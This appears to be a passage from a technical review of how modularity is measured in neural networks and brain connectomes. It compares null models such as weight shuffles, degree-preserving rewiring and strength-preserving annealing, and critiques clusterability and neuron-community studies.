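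The second null can correct the error or make it look like a real finding. Shuffling the weights within each layer changes nothing in this example, so every shuffle also scores 0.30 and the excess is zero. But suppose each layer has 100 neurons and we compare the network with Erdős–Rényi graphs that have the same 600 nodes and 50,000 links. By Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula, the best Q for those graphs is only about 0.06, so the untrained stack appears far more modular than chance. Because layering alone can raise Q, a raw Q from a deep network is hard to interpret, and so is a difference in Q between networks of different depths.

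### Distance in brains and its counterpart in neural networks

Neuroscientists face a milder version of this problem. Long connections in a brain use more material and energy, so most connections are short, and nearby regions form groups for that reason alone. *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* (Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with six artificial networks of equal density. The network with eight planted modules had the highest Q, followed by a lattice and a network that linked nodes according to distance. Both scored higher than the networks with two and four planted modules.

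They then divided a network of 1,014 brain regions, built from scans of 30 adults, into modules using two null models. The usual degree-preserving null gave four modules. The other null linked two regions at distance D with probability min(1, αe^(−βD)), so more distant regions were less likely to be linked. They chose α and β to match the number of real links and fit the real network as closely as possible. This null gave 82 modules, 31 of them statistically significant, and many modules spanned both hemispheres.

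The counts exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Betzel and colleagues multiplied the expected term by a resolution parameter and chose its value separately for each null (1 for the first and 2.6 for the second). Higher values produce smaller modules. At 2.1, the degree-preserving null gave 18 modules, eight of which contained a single region. The distance null also dropped the constraint on degrees, so distance was not the only change. The shape of the modules is better evidence that the null matters, because among modules of similar size, those from the distance null were more spread out in space.

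The degree-preserving null is arguably too lenient for brain data because it ignores the length of connections. Random rewiring keeps each region's number of links but makes many of them long, more than a real brain could sustain. A brain can then score higher than the null just because its connections are short. Zamani Esfahlani and colleagues call this null "far too liberal and almost a straw man" for brain data. It is still a fair test of whether the degrees alone account for the groups.

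Controlling for distance can also reveal structure. *Uncovering space-independent communities in spatial networks* (Expert, Evans and colleagues, 2010) studied mobile phone calls between 571 Belgian districts. The usual null model gave 18 compact regions. A null model that accounted for distance and the number of customers gave two large groups that closely followed the border between Dutch and French speakers. Together they contained about 75% of the districts. Brussels, which is mostly French-speaking but surrounded by Flanders, was in the French group.

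Q under the usual null was 0.80 on the normalised scale used by Expert and colleagues. Artificial call networks that kept only the customer numbers and the effect of distance averaged 0.71, so most of the score can arise without language groups. Under the distance null, Q was 0.09, but its z-score against the same kind of artificial networks was 803, compared with 55 under the usual null. Expert and colleagues warn that values of Q calculated with different nulls are not comparable.

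In a feedforward network, the closest counterpart to distance is the number of layers between two neurons. This constrains links more strictly than distance does in a brain, because neurons more than one layer apart cannot be linked at all, while long links in a brain are possible but take more resources. Skip connections, which carry signals past intermediate layers, make more links possible. Convolutional networks add real geometry because each filter joins only nearby positions in an image, although a graph with one node per channel merges those positions. When researchers assign neurons positions and penalize long connections, almost the same problem arises as in the brain.

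Even after we replace distance with layer gap, we have to choose what else the null model preserves. Expert and colleagues' null multiplies the importance of two nodes by a factor that depends on the distance between them. If we use each neuron's strength as its importance, the six-layer network still has a Q of 0.05, because the outer layers have half the strength of the others. Q falls to 0 if the null matches the strengths and the layer gaps at once, as Arthur does for spatial networks.

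That stricter null can hide a real division. Suppose training halved all the weights between layers 3 and 4. The share of weight inside the two groups would rise to 4/4.5, or 0.89, and a null that spreads weight evenly over the permitted links would give a Q of 0.09. The stricter null preserves the neurons' strengths, which in a stack of layers determine the total weight between each pair of adjacent layers. It would therefore reproduce the weak connection exactly and give a Q of 0. Before choosing between the two nulls, a researcher has to decide whether a weak connection between two layers counts as a module boundary.

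## Modules in trained networks, in weights and in activity

A test for modules that shuffles the weights within each layer does not count a weak connection between two layers as a boundary, because every shuffled copy has the same total weight between each pair of layers. Filan and colleagues used this test on several kinds of image classifiers. Their results change, sometimes completely, when the baseline is untrained networks instead of shuffled ones.

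### Twelve groups and one score

Filan and colleagues start from the graph of absolute weights and drop any neuron that has lost all its links. Finding the division with the lowest possible n-cut would take too long, so they approximate it with a method called spectral clustering. If A is the matrix of link weights and D is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' strengths, the algorithm computes the 12 eigenvectors of

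I − D⁻¹A

with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every neuron one number, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers. The 12 numbers serve as a neuron's coordinates, and a standard algorithm (k-means) sorts the neurons into 12 clusters of nearby points.

Suppose we pick one of the 12 groups at random, then pick one of the link ends attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the link's weight. The chance that this link leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by 12. If the neurons were divided into 12 groups of equal strength without regard to the weights, about 11/12 of each group's weight would leave it, and the n-cut would be about 11.

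Most of the experiments used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, in which every neuron feeds all the neurons in the next layer. Before training, their n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4, so even in the best division the algorithm found, about 86% of a group's connection weight linked it to other groups. Filan and colleagues call a fall in the n-cut a gain in absolute clusterability. A network has relative clusterability if its n-cut is also low compared with those of its 50 shuffles.

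### Two baselines, different verdicts

The table gives n-cuts averaged over five training runs. The MLPs and small convolutional networks (CNNs) were trained on MNIST, and VGG, a larger CNN, was trained on CIFAR-10. The L1 and L2 penalties discourage large weights, and pruning removes 90% of the weights during further training.

| Network | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled | Runs that beat all 50 shuffles |
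|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 10.02 | 10.2–10.4 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 10.2–10.4 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, L1 penalty | 9.06 | 10.2–10.4 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| MLP, L2 penalty | 9.64 | 10.2–10.4 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Small CNN, L2 penalty | 8.05 | 10.90–10.95 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, pruning | 10.46 | 10.90–10.95 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, dropout | 8.84 | 8.45–8.63 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
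| VGG, dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 8.45–8.63 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The plain MLP passes both tests by a small margin. After training, an average of 83.5% of a group's connection weight goes outside the group, compared with 84.7% in the shuffled networks.

With an L1 or L2 penalty, the MLPs become more clusterable than untrained networks but less clusterable than their own shuffles. After pruning, the L1 networks had an average n-cut of 10.06, compared with 2.72 for their shuffles. The L1 penalty pushes most weights towards zero and leaves a few large ones. Shuffling probably scatters these, leaving small sets of neurons almost disconnected from the rest and lowering the n-cut. In the trained network, the large weights may share neurons and so keep the graph connected.

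Trained networks sometimes had nearly disconnected groups too, which brought the n-cut close to zero in some runs with the L2 penalty. Filan and colleagues thought such a value did not reflect the bulk of the network, so they retrained until the n-cut was well above zero. That view is reasonable, but they were then selecting networks by the statistic under test, and they describe no similar filter for the shuffles. The discarded runs would have counted as extremely clusterable, so the L2 results may understate how often these networks were more clusterable than their shuffles.

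The untrained baseline has a different weakness. It can make the effect of pruning look like learned modularity, which is easiest to see when there is nothing to learn. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, too many for the networks to memorise. The n-cut averaged 10.29 before pruning, the same as in an untrained network, and 9.34 afterwards. The pruned networks therefore look clearly modular compared with an untrained one. But when their weights were shuffled, the n-cut averaged 9.33, so the whole fall came from having fewer weights.

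When trained for longer on only 3,000 random images, the networks without dropout memorised every label, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffles (8.75 against 9.15). Filan and colleagues conclude that clusterability is a by-product of learning or memorising. Random labels have no sub-tasks for separate modules to handle, so a network can evidently be more clusterable than its shuffles even when its task doesn't divide into parts.

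Convolutional networks did worse against the shuffles. None of the 40 pruned small CNNs, trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, was more clusterable than all of its shuffles. On MNIST without a penalty, the pruned networks were more clusterable than untrained ones but less clusterable than the average shuffle, with an n-cut 11 standard deviations higher. For VGG, 10 of 50 results were more clusterable than all their shuffles, nine of them from networks with both dropout and pruning.

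The six published classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, did better. Five had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffles, and the sixth, Inception-V3, had a lower n-cut than 99. The gaps vary widely. ResNet-34 had an n-cut of 6.318, while its shuffles averaged 6.375 with a standard deviation of 0.001, so a difference of less than 1% gave a z-score of −57. ResNet-18 differed from its shuffles by ten times as much (7.90 against 8.51), but its shuffles varied more, so its z-score was only −2.2. Both networks have a p-value of 0.01, and there was only one trained copy of each.

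To plant modules in an untrained MLP, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, strengthened the weights between neurons with the same tag, weakened the others and then trained the network as usual. After pruning on MNIST, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffles. Ordinary pruned MLPs differed from their shuffles by only 0.30, less than a tenth as much.

They also trained smaller MLPs with a penalty designed to lower the n-cut directly. Before pruning, the penalty lowered it from 10.02 to 8.93, but the shuffles of these networks averaged 8.14, and only one network in ten had a lower n-cut than all of its own shuffles. The penalty had changed the collection of weights in each layer, and shuffling preserved that change. A weight shuffle can therefore hide modularity that training aimed for, if training achieved it partly by changing the sizes of the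 weights.

The number of groups also matters. Nearly all the pruned MLPs beat 320 shuffles with 4, 7 or 10 groups, but none of the 40 did with 2 groups.

### Tasks with two halves

If modules form because parts of a network do separate jobs, a task with separable parts should produce more modules. Filan and colleagues tested this by squeezing two MNIST digits side by side into one image. In one version, both digits were the same, and the network had to name that digit. In the other, the digits were chosen independently, and the answer was the last digit of their sum. A network could solve the second version by identifying each digit separately and combining the results.

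After pruning, the networks that had to add the digits differed from their shuffles by 0.72, compared with 0.11 for those that saw the same digit twice. This fits the prediction. The same experiment with pictures of clothing, numbered by type, gave a much weaker contrast after pruning (0.41 against 0.35), and there the adding networks had the higher n-cut.

Comparing two tasks on one architecture is better controlled than comparing a trained network with an untrained one. But accuracy was about 92% on the adding task with digits and 99% on the other, so the adding task's greater difficulty could account for some of the difference. The n-cut also doesn't measure whether the groups follow the two halves of the image.

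Filan and colleagues also expected networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines to divide more cleanly than networks trained on either alone, but this prediction failed. Without dropout, the mixture gave an n-cut of 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits.

### Keeping the links that survive pruning

An ordinary shuffle of a pruned network moves the zeros along with the other weights, so it destroys the pattern of surviving links. An earlier version of this research, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), includes a baseline that shuffles only the non-zero weights, so every surviving link stays in place. The study used four groups, 320 shuffles of each kind and ten networks for each training method.

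| Pruned MLPs | Beat all ordinary shuffles | Beat all non-zero shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST, dropout | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

For Fashion-MNIST without dropout, the number of networks that are significantly clusterable falls from ten out of ten to none when they are compared with the non-zero shuffles. These counts somewhat overstate the change. The ten p-values against the non-zero shuffles lie between 0.034 and 0.252, and ten values that low would be very unlikely if the networks were no more clusterable than the shuffles, so some difference remains.

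On Fashion-MNIST, the networks trained with dropout average 1.73, their ordinary shuffles 2.02 and their non-zero shuffles 1.79. The pattern of surviving links therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the trained networks and the ordinary shuffles, and the placement of large and small weights on those links accounts for the rest. On MNIST, the pattern accounts for about two-thirds.

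The p-values also suggest a fault in the ensemble. They all match 1/321, 11/321, 21/321 and so on, in steps of ten, which 320 independent shuffles would almost never produce. The analysis seems to have counted each shuffle ten times. If so, there were only 32 different shuffles, and the smallest p-value they could support is about 0.03, not 0.003. For four of the ten Fashion-MNIST networks without dropout, only one of the 32 shuffles would then have scored better than the network.

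### What unequal neurons can do

Shuffling the weights doesn't preserve each neuron's total weight, so neurons with unequal totals can look like modules, as they did in the matrix of four weights. In wide layers, shuffling brings every neuron's total close to the average.

If all the weights connecting three wide layers are equal, the lowest possible n-cut for two groups is 1.0. If we then triple the incoming weights of half the middle neurons, divide their outgoing weights by three, and do the reverse to the other half, the first half (receivers) gets 90% of the weight from the first layer, and the other half (senders) has 90% of the weight going to the third. When we group the first layer with the receivers and the third layer with the senders, only a tenth of each group's weight leaves it, and the n-cut is 0.2.

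Shuffling the weights within each layer brings the n-cut back to nearly 1.0, so the altered network looks strongly clusterable. A random baseline that preserved each neuron's total incoming and outgoing weights would reproduce the altered network exactly, so the gap in n-cut would be zero.

The alteration may not even affect what the network computes. A ReLU, a common type of neuron, passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. If we triple its incoming weights and bias and divide its outgoing weights by three, the network's output stays the same. When Filan and colleagues trained networks with the penalty on the n-cut, they guarded against this by rescaling the neurons to a standard size. They describe no such step for the networks in the first table.

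Neither paper has a baseline that keeps each neuron's total weight. The non-zero shuffle comes closest because it keeps each neuron's number of links, and it removes much of the gap when dropout is used. Without a baseline that keeps total weight, we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from differences in neurons' total weight. In some networks, strong shared neurons could instead make the trained graph harder to divide than its shuffles, as may have happened with the L1 penalty.

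### Groups of units that behave alike

Groups found in the weights might still matter to how a network works, whatever produced them. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports a test on one Fashion-MNIST network, divided into ten groups. The researchers switched off a group's neurons in one layer and measured the loss of accuracy. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of neurons of the same size from that layer.

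Nine of the 24 parts counted as important. Each made up at least 5% of its layer, and removing it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than removing any of the random sets did. The largest drop was 18.7 points, against an average of 0.4 for the random sets. The random sets match each part in size and layer but not in the strength of its neurons. Removing a group that happened to contain the strongest neurons in its layer would therefore lower accuracy unusually far, even if those neurons had nothing else in common.

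Researchers can also group units by what they do rather than by their weights. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared several ways of doing this in 249 small MNIST classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. Input-based measures treat two units as similar if their activity varies together across images or if they are sensitive to the same pixels. Output-based measures depend on how changes in the two units affect the network's output or its error. For each measure, the researchers searched for the grouping of each layer's units with the highest Q.

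Their main finding was that the input-based groups rarely matched the output-based ones. When they repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks, they found that this mismatch was already present before training and that training slightly reduced it, so learning did not create it. Much of the agreement among the output-based measures was also present before training, whereas agreement among the input-based measures appeared only with training.

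Dropout raised Q more than the L1 and L2 penalties did, although Lange and colleagues had predicted that dropout would lower Q. The number of groups hardly changed. Q rose because the units within each group became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another that dropout switched off. Lange and colleagues remark that this redundancy has little to do with the ordinary meaning of a module, and suggest that it may also explain why dropout made the MLPs of Filan and colleagues more clusterable. Comparison with an untrained baseline cannot distinguish redundancy from a division of labour, because training produces both.

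They also question the null model in Q, which was designed for links between nodes. Here it calculates the expected similarity of two units from their average similarity to all the others. They think it is an open problem whether this is the right standard for judging when two units are surprisingly similar.

### Groups chosen for a task

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, looked for groups of weights that serve particular tasks. They trained a network on five arithmetic rules at once, including a + b and a × b, with a separate block of outputs for each rule. They removed the weights one at a time and, for each rule, selected the quarter of each weight matrix whose removal changed that rule's output most. When they ran the network with only one rule's selected weights, it kept much of its accuracy on that rule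 and lost accuracy on the others.

They claim that a penalty favouring sparse weights makes such groups form. The baselines are networks trained with no penalty or with an L2 penalty, 30 runs of each, using the same architecture, tasks and selection procedure. They measured specialisation by scoring, from 0 to 1, how concentrated the selected weights' influence was on single rules. In the last of the three hidden-layer matrices, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong L1 penalty.

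This is good evidence that the penalty raises the score, but weaker evidence that the network formed modules. Each output belongs to one rule, so a hidden neuron with a single outgoing link can affect only one rule, wherever that link leads. Sparse wiring near the output would therefore raise the score even if the links were placed at random. Shuffling the weights within each layer of the penalised networks and recomputing the score would measure this effect. The main text reports neither this test nor a comparison with random selections of the same number of weights. The accuracy figures count correct bits, so they should be compared with the score from random guessing, which is about half, rather than with zero.

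A test of reuse is more convincing. Shi and colleagues fed the output of the addition weights into the multiplication weights, and the combination computed a(a + b) without further training. With the stronger penalties, its accuracy matched or exceeded that of the full network, which would be unlikely with randomly selected weights. Reuse also worked in networks trained without a penalty, but it took many more weights. Sparsity therefore made the reusable parts smaller but was not needed to produce them.

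In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) worked with much larger units, the weight matrices of three language models from the Llama 2 family. They pruned each model separately for 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They used ChatGPT to list the cognitive skills, such as planning or working memory, that the questions required. They then linked matrices that mattered for the same skills and divided the resulting network into communities.

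The communities differed significantly in their mix of skills, but that test is circular because the links that defined the communities came from the same skills. Two other comparisons avoid this problem, and neither supports the idea of specialised modules. When Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills themselves, the groups matched the categories of cognitive science about as well as random groups would. The scores ranged from about −0.05 to 0.08 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

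They also fine-tuned the models on questions that drew on a community's skills. Updating only that community gave no clear accuracy advantage over updating the same number of randomly chosen matrices, and updating all the matrices worked best. However, the weights changed most when the community was the target. The number of matrices cannot explain this, but a different mix of layers, or of attention and other matrices, might.

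### Neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for small groups of neurons that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses again and again. For each of ten million prompts, they scored every neuron at the last position by

|h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. The score estimates how much the neuron contributes to that prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked pairs that appeared together far more often than their separate frequencies would imply. This step has its own null model, which stops neurons that appear on many prompts from being linked to everything. A community-detection algorithm then divided the graph at six levels of detail, and they kept communities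 of up to 128 neurons.

They tested the communities on new prompts by switching neurons off and measuring the change in the model's predictions as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A community had to pass three tests in the same set of layers:

- Switching off the community changes the prediction by at least 0.7, so the community is necessary.
- Switching off the other neurons in those layers, apart from a few that are nearly always active, changes it by at most 0.2, so the community is sufficient.
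- Switching off the community as well changes it by at least 0.7. Otherwise sufficiency would mean little, because the layers would hardly matter.

Some community passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts, in at least four layers on 8.7%, and in at least twelve on 3.3%. The communities are partial explanations, since the attention components and all the other layers keep running as usual.

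One community handles the word after "an". Switching off six of its neurons, spread over six layers, gave a median change of 4.99, while keeping only those six plus four always-active neurons gave a median change of 0.053. Switching off six random neurons changed almost nothing, but this is a weak baseline. The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, and most have little effect on any one prediction, so almost any six neurons chosen for their influence would beat it.

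A stricter baseline exchanges neurons between communities within each layer. Each shuffled community keeps its size and layers, and each neuron stays in the same number of communities. All the neurons come from communities that explained at least one prompt, so they are influential. Shilov and colleagues ran this comparison separately, on communities discovered from one million prompts. The real communities covered 9.94% of the test prompts, while the shuffled ones covered 2.91%.

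Shuffling the same neurons into different groups thus preserves nearly 30% of the coverage. The shuffled groups do slightly better than communities built from neurons chosen by activation alone, which covered between 2.5% and 2.7%. One reason may be that some neurons account for most of a community's effect. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the average change from 0.05 to 7.37. A shuffled group that contains such a neuron might pass the tests even if its other neurons contribute little.

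The remaining seven percentage points depend on which neurons are grouped together. But the shuffle does not match how often neurons matter on the same prompts. The neurons in a real community were chosen because they matter on the same prompts, while those in a shuffled one may never be important at the same time. A harder test would exchange only neurons that matter on similar prompts, to show whether a community's exact membership matters or whether other neurons active on the same prompts would work as well. Shilov and colleagues report a single shuffled set, which gives no measure of spread, but a threefold difference over 852,263 prompts is unlikely to be due to chance in one shuffle.

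## Baselines that keep each neuron's connections

The shuffles in the clusterability studies change each neuron's total weight, so a network that is more clusterable than its shuffled versions may have real modules or just a few neurons with unusually large total weights. Comparing the network with a strength-preserving null, in which each neuron keeps its total weight, can distinguish these cases. The methods for building such a null start with an algorithm that preserves only each neuron's degree, or number of connections.

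### Swapping the ends of links

The usual algorithm starts from the real network and repeatedly swaps the ends of two links. It picks two links at random, A→B and C→D, and replaces them with A→D and C→B. A and C still send one link each, and B and D still receive one each, so no degree changes. If a swap would join a node to itself or duplicate an existing link, the algorithm leaves the network unchanged. In *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016), Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues trace the swap back to 1891.

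A rejected swap must still count as a step if the algorithm is to sample graphs uniformly. Milo, Kashtan and colleagues, in *On the uniform generation of random graphs with prescribed degree sequences*, give a small example in which one node sends ten links, another receives ten, and ten nodes in the middle each send one and receive one. There are 91 graphs with these degrees. In one, every path from the sender to the receiver goes through a middle node. In the other 90, the sender also links directly to the receiver. The first graph allows 90 different swaps and each of the others allows 17. If the algorithm counted only successful swaps, it would visit each graph in proportion to the number of swaps that graph allows, and the first graph would turn up once in 18 draws instead of once in 91. When Milo and colleagues counted the rejections, all 91 graphs came up about equally often in 100,000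 draws.

The algorithm also needs enough swaps, because after only a few the randomised copy still has most of the original network's links. In a gene regulation network from the bacterium *E. coli*, the number of small three-node patterns settled after about one swap per link, and Milo and colleagues found 100 per link more than adequate for many networks. Brain researchers often use fewer, such as the ten or so per link in *Resolving inter-regional communication capacity in the human connectome*. There is no practical formula for the number required, so Dutta, Fosdick and Clauset (2021), in *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences*, track how strongly nodes tend to link to others of similar degree, and treat the network as randomised once this value stops drifting. By then, clustering and path length had settled too. A researcher looking for modules could track the n-cut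 in the same way.

### Keeping the weights as well

Rewiring a weighted network requires choosing which weight goes on each new link. With real-valued weights, usually no arrangement of the original weights exactly preserves the total weight of every node's links, so either the weights or the totals have to change a little. Ansmann and Lehnertz (2012), in *Constrained randomisation of weighted networks*, used one set of random networks that kept the totals and another that kept the weights. The two most common methods in brain research keep the weights and approximate the totals.

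Rank matching, which Mikail Rubinov and Olaf Sporns introduced in *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks*, assigns the original weights to rewired links while closely preserving each node's total weight, or strength. The algorithm gives each link an expected weight proportional to the product of its two nodes' shortfalls from their original totals. It ranks the links by expected weight and the original weights by size, then picks a link at random and gives it the weight of the same rank. It updates the two nodes' shortfalls and repeats these steps for the remaining links and weights. It handles positive and negative weights separately. On 18 networks of brain activity, the resulting strengths had a correlation of at least 0.99 with the real ones.

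The second method is simulated annealing, which Milisav, Bazinet and colleagues (2024) tested in *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks*. It exchanges the weights of two random links and measures E, the mean squared difference between the new strengths and the real ones. If E falls, the exchange stands. If E rises by ΔE, the exchange stands with probability

e^(−ΔE/T)

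where T is a "temperature" that the algorithm gradually lowers. Accepting some bad exchanges early on keeps it from getting stuck in an arrangement that no single exchange can improve. On four brain networks with 10,000 randomised versions each, annealing reproduced the order of the strengths almost perfectly and did better than rank matching every time. It did worse on networks with very few links or very skewed weights, a description that fits many heavily pruned neural networks.

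A null that preserves more of a network can make a test easier to pass. Milisav and colleagues looked for a weighted "rich club", a set of highly connected nodes with unusually strong links to one another. In one of their two brain datasets, only the stricter, annealed null gave a significant result, probably because the plain degree-preserving null gave the highly connected nodes stronger connections than they really have. They also compared the two nulls on 37 networks from other fields, and in 97% of them the annealed versions were less modular than the plain ones. A real network would therefore usually look more modular when compared with the annealed null.

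### A network with a fly's wiring

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) tested whether an artificial network learns faster when it has the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system. The network has 45,669 nodes and about 1.5 million links, but its recurrent part has only 734 trainable parameters because many links share parameters. Its input was moving edges, and a linear decoder had to identify their direction from the network's activity.

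Dhiman first compared the fly network with a random graph that matched only its numbers of nodes, links and self-links. After five training steps, the fly network had a loss of 0.514 against 0.698 for the random graph, and its mean activity was 0.656 against 1.861. But both networks had started from parameters already trained on the fly's wiring. When Dhiman started both from the same random parameters, the random graph's loss was 0.002 lower and its mean activity was only 0.032 higher.

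Dhiman then replaced the random graph with five degree-preserving rewirings and trained each from three random seeds. The rewired networks had an average loss of 0.5172, compared with 0.5155 for the fly's wiring, and their average activity was slightly lower than the fly network's.

The shared starting point had already removed about 97% of the activity advantage and all of the gap in loss, although the abstract attributes the removal of the activity advantage to the degree-preserving null. The rewiring also used only 250,000 swaps for 1.5 million links, or 0.17 per link, which would have left roughly 70% of the links in place. The rewired graphs would therefore probably behave much like the original whether or not the exact wiring mattered.

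The networks may not have learned anything after five steps. The decoder's target is the pair of coordinates of a point on a circle. If the loss is averaged over the two coordinates, as in most software, a decoder that always output zero would score 0.5, slightly better than any of the networks trained from random parameters. (The formula in the paper adds the coordinates, which would make that score 1.) The experiment is good evidence that the original advantage came from the starting parameters, but it provides little evidence about whether a fly's wiring would help in longer training.

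### Separating wiring from weights

*Is Newborn Wiring Special?* uses maps of human brain wiring as reservoirs. A reservoir is a recurrent network with fixed weights, where only a linear readout of the network's activity is trained. Earlier research found that human brain wiring performs better as a reservoir than rewired versions of it. But rewiring a weighted network changes both which regions connect and which connections carry the large weights.

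To separate them, the researchers added a third kind of network, which has the real wiring but weights placed by the null model's own rule. If s is the real network's score, s̄ the average score of these intermediate networks, and μ and σ the mean and standard deviation for the rewired networks, then

(s − μ)/σ = (s̄ − μ)/σ + (s − s̄)/σ

The left side is the usual z-score, which the researchers call the naive effect. The first term on the right measures the effect of the wiring by comparing two kinds of network with the same weight rule but different wiring. The last term measures the effect of where the weights are placed by comparing two networks with the same wiring. The researchers recommend averaging over at least 25 random placements, because a single one adds noise of about one z unit, enough to change the sign of the wiring effect for some people.

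The task was to imitate a nonlinear system from its inputs. The table gives the share of the naive effect that came from weight placement.

| Null model | Share, five adults | Share, 200 adults | Wiring effect left in the 200 (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-preserving, weights shuffled | 40% | 28% | 0.70 |
| Annealed | 77% | 56% | 1.31 |
| Rank-matched in one pass | 79% | 75% | 2.63 |

The estimates from the 200 adults are better. The researchers describe the first five as unrepresentative, with a naive effect against the degree-preserving null nearly twice the average. Even the larger sample's percentages depend on the setup. In a test with 20 adults and six settings of the reservoir's overall strength, the annealed null's share ranged from 3% to 91%, though the wiring effect was almost always positive. A stronger penalty on large readout weights nearly eliminated the wiring effect against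 the degree-preserving null.

The null in the last row is supposed to preserve node strengths, but it uses the quick method, which matched them at only 0.876. That method sorts the links once and never updates the ranking, so it puts the heaviest weights on links between strong nodes, which raises the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The experiment rescales every matrix to the same largest eigenvalue. This shrinks all the other weights in these nulls and leaves the average node with about half the total weight it has in the real network. The nulls then perform badly for a reason unrelated to wiring. On the five adults, the quick method gave a naive z of about 12, while the original procedure of Rubinov and Sporns gave 3.4, of which only 0.13 came from wiring.

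The study also measured 524 newborns, whose wiring outperformed the degree-preserving null by 2.3 z units on average. However, artificial small-world graphs with the same number of links, the same weights and closely matched strengths did at least as well. The newborn networks have useful structure beyond their degrees, but a simple procedure can produce that kind of structure.

### Whether to hold the degrees fixed

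A baseline that keeps every node's degree, or number of connections, takes the degrees as given and doesn't explain how they arose. *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs* reconstructed the networks of the macaque cortex and the worm *C. elegans* by balancing short wiring against short processing paths. This produced highly connected hubs, some of them in the same places as the real hubs. On this account, hubs are part of what the trade-off explains, and comparing the real network with a baseline that has the same hubs leaves that part out.

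The same problem affects the newborn data. Gestational age explained less than 2% of the variation in the wiring effect, and *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* attributes most of that small association to changes in the degrees (the number of links each region has). But each infant's null network has the same degrees as that infant's brain network, so if development acts mainly by changing degrees, this test would miss most of its effect.

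Fosdick and colleagues suggest comparing a network that grew over time with random networks that also grew. They also describe ecologists' debate over which null model to use. In 1979, Connor and Simberloff proposed one that keeps the number of species on each island and the number of islands each species occupies, and ecologists were still debating the choice some 40 years later.

There are also good reasons to keep the degrees. Rubinov (2016), in *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes*, found that networks built to have modules and hubs develop hierarchies and rich clubs as by-products. A researcher who tests for all four against baselines without hubs or modules, and reports them as separate discoveries, is partly counting the same facts more than once.

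For trained networks, I think the disagreement mostly goes away once the claim is specific enough. If a network is more clusterable than its weight shuffles but no more clusterable than strength-preserving nulls, its neurons' unequal total connection weights are enough to explain the score. Training may well have produced those totals, and comparing them before and after training would show whether it did. But the researcher can't claim that particular neurons connect preferentially to one another unless the network is also more clusterable than the strength-preserving nulls. Showing that those neurons perform a function together would take a separate test.

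### Rewiring a trained network

In a multilayer perceptron, the algorithm should choose both links from the same pair of adjacent layers, so that every swap respects the architecture. This works only after pruning, because in a dense layer every permitted link already exists and the algorithm would reject every swap.

Swapping signs avoids this problem. Suppose A and B are in one layer and C and D in the next, with positive weights from A to C and from B to D and negative weights from A to D and from B to C. Reversing all four signs leaves each neuron with the same number of positive and negative links. Rubinov and Sporns used this swap on fully connected brain networks. Annealing can then place the weights so that each neuron roughly keeps its positive and negative totals, both incoming and outgoing. Jankowski and colleagues' scrambling experiments suggest that these are the properties to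 keep. In networks with ReLU neurons, the researcher should first rescale the neurons to a standard size, since their totals can change without affecting the output. Glaviano's *Unbiased Randomization of Weighted Bipartite Networks with Exact Degree and Strength Sequences* describes an algorithm that keeps link counts and weight totals exactly in two-layer weighted networks, so an exact method may follow.

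Because shared weights have to move together, the natural unit to swap in a convolutional network is the whole filter between two channels. Dhiman moved the ends of links but kept the shared parameters attached to those links. This preserved the number of parameters, but a link could end up with a parameter meant for a different pair of cell types.

This kind of baseline is harder to define for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their layers read from and write to a shared vector, and rotating that vector's coordinates throughout the model can change nearly every weight while leaving the output essentially the same. A coordinate's total weight is therefore partly arbitrary. The neurons inside each layer are better defined, because each has one set of weights for reading from the shared vector and another for writing to it. A researcher could keep each set intact and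 shuffle which reading set is paired with which writing set. This would preserve the magnitude of the weights in each set, but it's a looser test than degree-preserving rewiring.

To test whether the learned wiring improves performance, the rewired networks need to be trained too, from the same starting parameters and for long enough to learn the task. Rewiring the finished network without retraining it isn't enough, because almost any disruption would lower its accuracy.

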